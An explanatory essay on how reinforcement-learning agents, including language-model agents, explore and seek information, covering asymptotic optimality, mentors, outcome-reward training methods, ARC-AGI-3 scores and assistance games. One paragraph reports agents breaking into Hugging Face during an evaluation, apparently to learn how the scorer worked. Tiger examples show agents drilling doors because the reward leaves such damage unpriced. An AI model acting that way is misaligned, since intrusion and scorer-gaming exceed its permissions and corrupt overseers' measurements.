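- No computable agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because one can program a world that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent's action differs from the one its own program would choose.
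- If the agent becomes more farsighted in proportion to its age, no agent of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With ordinary discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent does exist. It resembles AIXI with added bursts of exploration, and no computer could run it.

The proof of the first result uses two buttons. "Up" gives 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.36 or less. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some time $T$. A second world is identical until $T$, but after that the third press of "down" in a row gives 1, and so does every further press. The agent no longer presses "down" three times in a row, so it never discovers the difference. Its value is at most 1/2, although 0.81 is always available.

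An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores only about 14 times in its first million steps, but it never stops for good. Choosing when to explore isn't enough, though, because some discoveries take many unrewarded steps in a row. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) solves this with an agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner".

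Most of the time, Inq maximizes expected reward on its current beliefs, as AIXI does. It also considers *expeditions*, which are plans of $m$ steps chosen to give the largest expected information gain about which world it is in. At each step, it takes the action that belongs to a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\text{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the information that the expedition was expected to supply when it began and $\eta$ sets how inquisitive the agent is. The first term ensures that the probabilities for all expeditions never add up to more than 1, and it makes long ones rare. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so its chance of completing a particular three-step expedition in this way is at most $(1/36)^3$, or one in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed itself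 to long expeditions would keep suffering large drops in the value of its policy.

They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including random ones, as long as there is a limit to how farsighted it becomes. If Inq kept exploring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain more information than the finite entropy of its prior allows, so its probability of exploring must fall toward zero. Because Inq always has some chance of starting any informative expedition, this fall means that it has little left to learn about any course of action within its horizon.

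Inq's reward function has no term for seeking information. Inq seeks information because of its method $M$, which sometimes ignores reward. Inq gives up expected reward, by its own beliefs, on every expedition that AIXI would have declined, but it has a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Each agent is therefore best by a different measure of success.

### An agent that tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a less attractive guarantee when some mistakes can't be undone, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable hell counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would be better.

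Cohen and colleagues formalize this weakness in a theorem. Their assumption, called *No Heaven*, is that in the agent's actual world, its value never approaches the maximum, as it would if the agent received nearly the highest possible reward forever. Under this assumption, they first prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything. For any computable policy, any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps, the agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy from that situation for that many steps infinitely often.

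The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries something $n$ times and then never again. There is another computable world that is identical to the actual one until try $n+1$ and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent never makes that try, so it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the second world, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

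In a version of Tiger that goes on forever, the tiger is placed at random again after each door is opened, and rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Occasionally, the agent hears ten sounds in a row from the left, so the tiger is almost certainly behind the left door. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will still open that door again and again, because it can't rule out a world in which the next attempt leads to heaven.

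Suppose the agent keeps coming into situations from which some policy would destroy it with probability at least $\varepsilon$. It will follow that policy infinitely often, and its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if such situations stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if they do, because they argue that anything able to act freely in the real world is also able to destroy itself. They note that even a pen can be dangerous, as psychiatric hospitals know. So the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the dangerous situations make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

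The result is less alarming than it sounds. "Incapacitated" would also describe a capable agent behind a well-placed guard rail. The theorem sets no time limit, so the agent might be destroyed only after its useful life is over. And the theorem applies only to agents that treat every computable world as a real possibility, including worlds where the hundredth fall from a roof brings paradise. It is a stronger argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal than against exploring. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was right not to try it. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so it can also avoid such experiments. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great.

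Whether AIXI stops exploring at the right time depends entirely on its prior. Under one prior it gives up on a good price or a good bush too early, and under another it walks off a cliff it believed was harmless.

### Mentors, pessimism and forgiving worlds

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to have a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, maximizes expected reward on its current beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose its action. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot about the world or about the mentor's policy. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can end up better than the mentor.

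They tested Mentee on a 10×10 grid with walls, squares that often gave a reward of 1, and traps that gave −30 at every step after an agent entered. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. The comparison isn't quite even, since the mentor knew where the traps were and the other agents had nobody to ask, but a designer who has such a mentor should use it.

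Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and nothing guarantees its safety when it acts on its own beliefs. The mentor could instead veto dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognize the danger, but they doubt that it always can. A person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent began to carry it out.

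A pessimistic agent doesn't need a mentor. In one version, the agent keeps a range of plausible models of the world and maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them. This protects it from cliffs, but it can also make it explore too little. A pessimistic caterpillar that thinks the bush could plausibly be empty will stay on its weed at any discount factor, because under the worst model looking only loses reward. How much a pessimistic agent learns depends on how wide a range of models the designer makes it guard against.

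A third approach is to restrict the world. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, so the agent can get from any state to any other and recover from every mistake. Designers can make this partly true by training a driving agent in a simulator, or by allowing only actions from which the agent can probably return. Parents similarly arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed for an ergodic environment may fail catastrophically in one that isn't, because the assumption rules out mistakes that can't be reversed.

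### What the reward leaves unpriced

These are all dangers to the agent itself, which loses future reward if it is destroyed. Gathering information can also harm people or their property, and a reward function with no term for information does not discourage that harm unless the designer has added a penalty for it.

Suppose the agent in Tiger can also drill a hole in one of the doors and look through. Drilling gives −1, the same as listening, but it shows for certain where the tiger is. Drilling and then opening the right door gives a total of 9, while the best policy for listening gives 5.2. The zookeeper may not want a hole in the door of a tiger's cage, but the reward function has no penalty for holes, so an optimal planner drills. An epistemic term wouldn't prevent this, since it would also reward what the agent learned through the hole.

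In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the intrusion seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. If a score counts only results, an agent can raise it by learning how the scorer works and loses no points for breaking in to find out.

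The keeper can stop the drilling with any penalty on it above 3.8 points, the difference between the two totals. But an agent that can also lift the door off its hinges to look inside will do that instead, unless the keeper has penalized that too or limited in advance what the agent can touch.

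## What agents learn when only outcomes are rewarded

A planner can work out how long to listen for the tiger because it has a model of the doors and the sounds. Most agents built on language models don't plan this way. Developers train them by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, and an algorithm makes the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. The reward is often an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result. Here the method $M$ is a training run. The policy with the highest expected reward still gathers information whenever that helps with the task, but training may not find that policy.

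An agent can explore within an episode by listening before it opens a door. It also has to explore across episodes, trying many ways of behaving, including listening and then opening the door on the quiet side, before training can reinforce the ones that work. The agent can therefore learn to explore within an episode only from attempts that already include some exploring.

### Learning to explore from random attempts

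Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether an agent trained only to maximize task reward would learn to explore. They expected this to require three conditions. The task has to repeat, so that early discoveries are useful later. The agent needs enough memory to carry those discoveries from one attempt to the next. Training has to credit early actions with rewards that arrive in later attempts.

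The simpler task was a bandit with three options, each of which gave a reward with an unknown probability. After each episode, these probabilities had a $1/n$ chance of changing, so the agent had an average of $n$ episodes to use what it had learned. The other task was Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal to find and holes to avoid. The agent received a reward of $1/t$ for reaching the goal after $t$ steps, and the grid also stayed the same for an average of $n$ episodes.

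The researchers trained the agent, a version of the small language model Llama 3.2 3B, to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. They then weakened or removed one condition at a time. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an agent that knows the best policy from the start. Memory is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

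| What the researchers changed | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (30 episodes per task, 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | — |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same | 0.408 |

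With all three conditions in place, the bandit agent beat posterior sampling, which scored 0.614, and it did so without any bonus for exploring. (Posterior sampling aims at good performance over much longer runs.)

The results for shorter tasks are weaker evidence than they look, because if the payout probabilities change after every episode, nothing the agent learns is ever useful, and even a perfect explorer would score about 0. The record of where the agent went in Frozen Lake is more direct evidence. In one grid, it gradually spread out from the start during the early episodes, then spent more of its time on routes to the goal. But in some runs the agent never found the goal, and in the worst ones it kept walking into walls.

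The third condition was unnecessary in the bandit. Without credit for later episodes, the agent learns to predict only the immediate reward, so information has no value to it, but it still explored. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's predictions vary irregularly with the details of its record, as if it were drawing each option's payout at random from the plausible values, roughly as posterior sampling does. They show that the agent's choices vary at first and become consistent as it gains experience, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. In Frozen Lake, where a useful discovery takes several steps in a row, removing the third condition lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

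All the training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random. The data therefore already included every option many times, and the model only had to learn when each was worth choosing. The researchers also filled the agent's memory with random experience before each test. Random data works if the useful behavior is short. In Tiger, about one random episode in 130 consists of three matching sounds followed by opening the door on the quiet side. A behavior that requires 20 exact choices among three actions would appear once in about 3.5 billion attempts. So the experiment shows that task reward can teach an agent to explore if the data already contains enough exploration. Language-model agents usually learn from their own attempts, which may not contain enough.

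### Counting only the best of several tries

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, propose a way to get more varied attempts without a bonus. They start from the observation that exploring pays only if the agent will face a similar choice again. (Listening for the tiger meets this condition, because it leaves both doors closed.) Their objective, *ReMax*, builds the second chance into training. The agent draws $M$ actions from its policy, and only the best one counts. If $\mu_a$ is the unknown value of action $a$, the objective is

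$$J^{M}_{\text{ReMax}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{m}\mu_{A_m}\Big],$$

where $M$ is now a number of tries, not a training method. With one try, this is ordinary expected reward.

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent is 75% sure that the right-hand lever is the good one. With one try, it should always pull that lever. With two tries, pulling the same lever twice wastes a try, so the best policy is to pull the left-hand lever 25% of the time. With five tries, the best policy is to pull it 43% of the time.

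ReMax also responds to how much the agent stands to discover. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 2, and a second has a 10% chance of always giving 10 and otherwise always gives 0. The second lever averages 1, but with two tries the best policy pulls it 31% of the time. If the second lever instead had an even chance of always giving 2 or always giving 0, it would still average 1, but the best policy would never pull it because it couldn't beat the first lever. An entropy bonus for varied actions, a common alternative, treats the two cases alike because it depends only on average rewards.

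In bandits with ten options, ReMax did about as well over 1,000 choices as established exploration methods. In larger tasks, an agent usually can't retry the same situation, so Nishimori and colleagues use a neural network's estimate of what each action would have earned. They also allow the number of tries to be fractional. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, between 1.2 and 1.4 tries worked best, and the agent outperformed one trained by a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a larger survival game, it did about as well as a well-tuned version of that algorithm.

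ReMax has no epistemic term, but it differs from the task objective $J_R$, which counts every attempt. The difference matters when failures are serious. If only the best of six attempts at Tiger counted, opening doors at random would average 8.3 points, while waiting for a lead of three could never earn more than 7. With 1.4 attempts, the same formula gives random opening a score of −32, so the numbers of attempts that worked best in MinAtar carry much less of this risk. Even so, counting only the best attempt suits training in a simulator better than learning where failures cause real harm.

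### Good questions that earn nothing

Language-model agents often have to ask for the information they need. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found that training on outcomes can leave such agents asking poor questions and making little use of the answers. They call this *information self-locking*. To succeed, an agent must both choose informative questions and revise its beliefs when it hears the answers, so neither ability earns reward without the other.

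Tiger shows how this works. Suppose the agent either opens a door at once, for −45, or listens once and then opens a door. After a sound, it opens the door on the quiet side with probability $u$. Its expected total for listening is then

$$77u-84.5.$$

If the agent ignores what it hears, $u$ is one half and the total is −46, one point less than if it hadn't listened. If it always uses the sound, the total is −7.5. Training therefore discourages listening until $u$ rises above about 0.51. But the agent can learn to use sounds only when it listens, so if it listens in one episode in 100, it learns this a hundred times more slowly than if it always listened. The stakes in Tiger are so high that a small improvement in $u$ is enough for training to favor listening. In many tasks, a single answer affects the total much less, so $u$ would have to improve more.

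Zou and colleagues prove a general version. Let $I$ be the average amount by which the agent's questions would raise the probability of the truth if a perfect Bayesian read the answers. Let $C$ measure how far the agent's own beliefs move toward the truth, adding up only the steps in the right direction. If both are small, a training step of size $\eta$ can increase them by at most about

$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

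where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. The agent's questions can't improve faster than its present use of answers allows, and its use of answers can't improve faster than its present abilities allow. These are speed limits, and they permit exponential growth, so the agent can escape with enough training. The proof also assumes that an agent's present ability limits how much information it can absorb, which is already part of the conclusion.

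The experiments are more persuasive. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, another small language model, on two tasks. In Preference Estimation, the agent estimates how much a user cares about each attribute of a product. It picks two items and a few attributes, and the user names the better item on those attributes. The comparison is informative only if each item is better on at least one of those attributes, because otherwise the answer is obvious. In MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient, can question a simulated patient, and then picks a diagnosis or other answer from a list. In this task, the researchers counted how many new facts each question brought out.

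In both tasks, the reward could rise during training while the questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. The agent's use of answers improved only a little. To find out why good questions weren't rewarded, the researchers kept the same questions and answers but replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a stronger method, either hand-written rules or a leading language model. Informative questions then went with higher rewards much more often, so the questions had been useful, but the agent hadn't been able to use the answers well enough to earn the reward.

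In another test on MediQ, they replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown".

| Agent | Score with real answers | Score with "Unknown" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points with real answers and by 25 without them. The whole improvement could therefore have come from better guesses based on the initial description. The patient's answers added 10.75 points before training and only 5.5 afterwards. The agent had also become more stubborn: a measure of how consistently it kept to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. (The paper's main results give this model 39.00 before ordinary training and 50.50 after it, so this test probably used a different run or setting.)

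Relying less on the patient isn't always a mistake, because a doctor doesn't need to ask many questions when the description is enough for a diagnosis. But the agent could still gain from asking, since a change to the training method later raised its MediQ score from 50.50 to 61.25.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a model of similar size, Qwen3-4B, before and after training on outcomes. They put both versions in the same situations and judged their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in Frozen Lake. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, and the trained version's advantage shrank or disappeared when few turns were left. The study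 didn't measure information-seeking directly, but an agent that can recover from errors still needs to gather information before an action whose harm can't be undone.

### Moving credit between steps

Zou and colleagues' remedy, *AReW*, leaves the reward unchanged. Their training algorithm gives each step an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better things went than expected, and makes steps with a high advantage more likely. AReW adjusts these advantages with simple labels. A question gets a positive label if it brings out something new and a negative one if, for example, the patient can't answer it. A change of belief gets a positive label if the agent becomes more confident in the correct answer, which the training data supplies. The new advantage is

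$$\hat A_t=A_t+\lambda u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The term $u_t$ is $1/P$ for each of the $P$ steps with a positive label and $-1/N$ for each of the $N$ steps with a negative one. If an episode has three informative questions and one useless one, the informative ones get $+1/3$ each and the useless one gets $-1$. These adjustments always add up to zero, so the agent can't collect extra credit by asking more questions.

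The table shows average rewards on test tasks, multiplied by 100. "Troubleshooting" is the harder version of a task in which the agent diagnoses a user's technical problem.

| Model and task | Outcome reward alone | With labels for questions | With labels for questions and beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, preferences, 2 attributes at a time | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Qwen 7B, preferences, 3 attributes at a time | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
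| Qwen 7B, MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Qwen 7B, troubleshooting | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |
| Llama 8B, preferences, 3 attributes at a time | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Llama 8B, MediQ | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |

Zou and colleagues report improvements in 27 of 28 comparisons, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is less certain. On the second task, the score was 80.3 with none of the labels reversed, 40.0 with 10% reversed at random, and 65.0 with 20% reversed. With half of them reversed, the labels carry no information, yet the score was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 without labels. Either uninformative labels help a little, or scores vary a lot between runs.

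They also tested AReW on part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. With outcome reward alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to talk customers through repairs and used its own tools less and less. This was the easiest way to make early progress, but it didn't work for problems that only the agent could fix. Over 70 training steps, the average reward reached 0.50 with AReW and 0.20 without it.

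AReW changes $M$ and not $R$, but it still favors steps that reveal information. Its labels could also favor looking under the cups in the tiger's room, because each look reveals something new. The designer's epistemic judgment now enters through the update instead of the reward, so it shifts credit among the steps of an episode but can't raise the episode's total.

### Adding a reward for information

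*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for information instead. It starts from *GRPO*, a common training method that has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from the group. For example, when all the attempts fail, one that asked for the right travel dates but got the booking wrong gets no more credit than one that never asked. With Qwen2.5-7B and five attempts per task, all attempts scored the same early in training in 31% to 38% of groups on two benchmarks and in 76% of groups on τ²-bench.

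InfoPO rewards a question according to how much the answer changes the agent's next action. Let $h_t$ be the conversation so far, $o_t$ the answer, and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ the tokens of the action that the agent takes next. The reward is

$$r_t=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\ln\pi(y_k\mid h_t,o_t,y_{<k})-\ln\pi(y_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big],$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the message "No information found" in place of the answer. Suppose a user says that they are leaving from Boston, and the agent's next action is the single token "Boston" in a search form. If the agent would choose it with probability 0.6 after the answer and 0.1 without it, the question earns $\ln 6\approx1.8$ nats.

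This reward is less likely than ordinary information gain to encourage an agent to collect trivia. Looking under a cup earns little if the agent then does what it would have done anyway. But an agent could earn the reward by repeating the user's answer in its next message, and a fact it won't need for several steps may earn nothing when the agent learns it. Kong and colleagues checked for a related problem, vague questions that draw out long replies. Of the turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were specific questions about something the task required and 12.4% were general, open-ended ones.

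The weight on this reward is largest when all attempts in a group get the same score and shrinks as their scores spread out. The table gives average scores across three benchmarks, and its second row shows a comparison with the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
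| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO with a fixed weight on information | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

The benefit depended on the changing weight. With a fixed weight, the larger model did slightly worse than the best other method. Without the task reward, the smaller model did no better than it had before training. On two of the benchmarks, agents trained with the full method took more turns at first and fewer later. On one of them, the agents' most informative exchanges moved to the start of the conversation. The extra calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long.

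Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed without earning some of this reward. If a user has one of eight equally likely intentions and the agent must identify the right one 90% of the time, it needs at least 1.56 nats of information in total. This minimum depends on the task, so it also applies to an agent trained on outcomes alone. The proof shows that the agent needs information, but leaves open whether the designer has to reward it for getting any.

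A smaller experiment shows that these rewards may help for reasons unrelated to information. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by choosing documents to read. With outcome reward alone, its score rose from 0.252 to 0.430 and then fell to zero. With an added reward for documents that made the correct answer more probable, it reached 0.518. The score fell to zero because the model stopped writing its answers in the required form. Every attempt then got the same penalty, which left GRPO no differences to learn from. Identical scores were more likely because each group contained only two attempts. Dou attributes the fix to the variation that the added reward introduced, so a different reward that varied between attempts might have worked too.

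Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, address agents that get stuck in loops, such as one that keeps repeating a household command after it has failed. They subtract a small amount from the reward whenever an observation is identical to an earlier one in the same episode. This is sensible if a repeated message means nothing happened. In Tiger, however, it would penalize the agent for hearing a second sound from the left, even though that sound is informative.

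These results make it hard to argue that the reward must change. Zou and colleagues got large gains with the original reward, and Kong and colleagues got moderate ones with a new term. The two papers use different tasks and comparisons, so their gains can't be ranked. The agents lacked a way to tell which steps had been useful, and a designer can supply that through either the reward or the update. If the update can't be changed, adding a reward term for seeking information is a reasonable substitute, as it was for the open-loop planner. InfoPO's declining weight also fits this view, since the agent needs the extra signal less once outcomes begin to separate good attempts from bad ones.

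### Leading agents in unfamiliar games

The models trained in these experiments are small. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.67 on MediQ without this training, higher than every trained model in Zou and colleagues' results. But it scored only 21.15 on the preference task with three attributes, where the trained Qwen reached 80.33, so a more capable model doesn't automatically ask better questions in every task.

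The clearest recent evidence on how the strongest models explore comes from a set of puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced them, lists exploration as one of four abilities the benchmark tests. The agent gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring divides the number of actions a good first-time human player took on each level by the number the agent took, then squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores badly, while thinking doesn't count as an action.

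| Model, 2026 | What the model kept between actions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model in March | Standard setup | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning was discarded | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, run by OpenAI | Its reasoning, with older material summarized | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard setup | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Its reasoning, with older material summarized | 99.9% |

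The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. They are not from the same test setup, but they suggest that memory makes a large difference. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. (The tripling in the title must refer to a different starting score, since 38.3 is almost five times 7.8.) Rentschler and Roberts found that a much smaller model also depended on memory in Frozen Lake.

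ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. With only its own notes, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about \$26,000 against \$48,000, because the model needed fewer actions. Thinking harder about each observation replaced some of the exploring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so some of these figures may have changed. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% by December, also with a special setup.

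Some developers instead build exploration into the software around a model. *OPINE-World* (2026) uses ontology-error-prioritized interactive exploration, which steers the agent toward interactions that expose errors in its model of the game. It has a self-reported score of 78.4% on a separate leaderboard for such projects. GPT-6 Astra's higher score shows that a model can do very well without software designed for these particular games, although the two scores come from different leaderboards.

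These scores don't show that outcome reward alone taught the models to explore, because the companies haven't described the training in enough detail. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and speculates that the company may have rewarded exploration and rule discovery on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 had a much smaller lead over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

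The games also make the need to explore obvious, since an agent without instructions or a stated goal can do little else. A wasted move only lowers its score. In MediQ, the trained agent could skip the questions and still be right more than half the time. A request to book a flight next week can also look complete, even though it leaves out the day and the airport. If the agent guesses these correctly often enough, outcome reward gives it little reason to learn to ask.

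## Uncertainty about the goal itself

A user who asks for a flight next week usually knows which day they mean, but the agent doesn't. The hidden fact is part of the goal, so the agent is uncertain about its own reward function. The earlier argument about expected reward also applies to hidden facts about the goal. An agent can therefore treat an unclear goal as it treats an unseen tiger, but only if the designer keeps that uncertainty in the agent's model.

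### Two readings of one instruction

Suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the old version of a report. There is an 80% chance that they mean the first draft and a 20% chance that they mean last year's edition. The reward is 10 for deleting the right file, −30 for deleting the wrong one, and −1 for asking. Deleting the draft at once has an expected reward of $0.8\times10-0.2\times30=2$. Asking first has an expected reward of $10-1=9$, so the assistant asks.

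Now suppose the designer decides in advance to base the reward on the more likely interpretation. The assistant calculates a reward of 10 for deleting the draft immediately and 9 for asking first, so it has no reason to ask.

Averaging the two readings into one fixed reward doesn't help. Deleting the draft then gives 2, which is the correct expected value, and deleting last year's edition gives −22. But the assistant now undervalues information, as the open-loop planner did. It values asking at only 1 because it assumes that the reward will be the same whatever the user answers.

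| What the assistant treats as its reward | Value it calculates for deleting the draft | Value it calculates for asking | What the user gets on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either reading, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| The likelier reading | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| The average of the two readings | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding a reward for information gain wouldn't fix the last two assistants. Each is certain of its goal, so it expects to gain no information about that goal from the user's answer, and the added reward would be zero at any weight. A flat bonus of 2 points for asking would make them ask, but they would then delete the draft whatever the user said.

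The first assistant doesn't always ask. If it gives the likelier reading a probability of $p$, deleting the draft is worth $40p-30$, so it stops asking once $p$ exceeds 0.975. It also asks less when mistakes are easy to correct. If a mistake loses only 4 points because the user can restore the wrongly deleted file and point to the right one, acting first is worth $10-0.2\times4=9.2$, slightly more than asking.

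### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this idea a general form, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. The robot's belief about $\theta$ changes as it learns, but its objective stays the same. For example, if it notices that someone wants coffee every morning, it learns to bring them coffee and doesn't come to want coffee itself.

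Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, even though the objective has no term for either. Their example has two rounds. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

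Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

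Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP because $\theta$ is the only private information, whereas problems in which two players know different things are usually even harder than POMDPs. The hidden state combines the state of the world with $\theta$, and the robot needs to remember only the current state of the world and its own belief about $\theta$. The argument for a task-only reward therefore applies here too, as does the difficulty of the computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact method that reduces this difficulty by an exponential factor. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught, and the robot earned more by treating the human's actions as lessons.

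The assistant defers to the user for the same reason it asks questions. Suppose it can't ask which file the user means, but it can announce that it will delete the draft and let the user cancel. If the user cancels only when the plan is wrong, announcing the plan has an expected value of $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$, compared with 2 for deleting the draft without notice. The same researchers analyzed this kind of choice in 2017 as the *off-switch game*. The assistant accepts being stopped because a user who stops it probably knows something about the goal that it doesn't.

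### Learning the goal first, or along the way

A more common approach is to learn a reward function first and then have the agent maximize it. Chatbots are usually trained this way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare responses, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the model scores highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that maximizing the score of a single response discourages a chatbot from asking what the user meant.

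In 2020 Rohin Shah and co-authors compared the two approaches and argued for assistance, because it uses a single policy both to learn about the reward and to act on it. In the file example, suppose that half the time the folder contains only one old file, so the instruction isn't ambiguous. An assistant that has to settle the goal before it starts work does best by asking every time, which earns 9 points. One that can open the folder first asks only if it finds both files, and averages 9.5 points.

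An assistant can also help before it knows the goal. If someone is reaching for one of two cups, a robot arm can start moving toward both. A system that waits until it can confidently predict the goal may have to wait until the person has almost picked up the cup.

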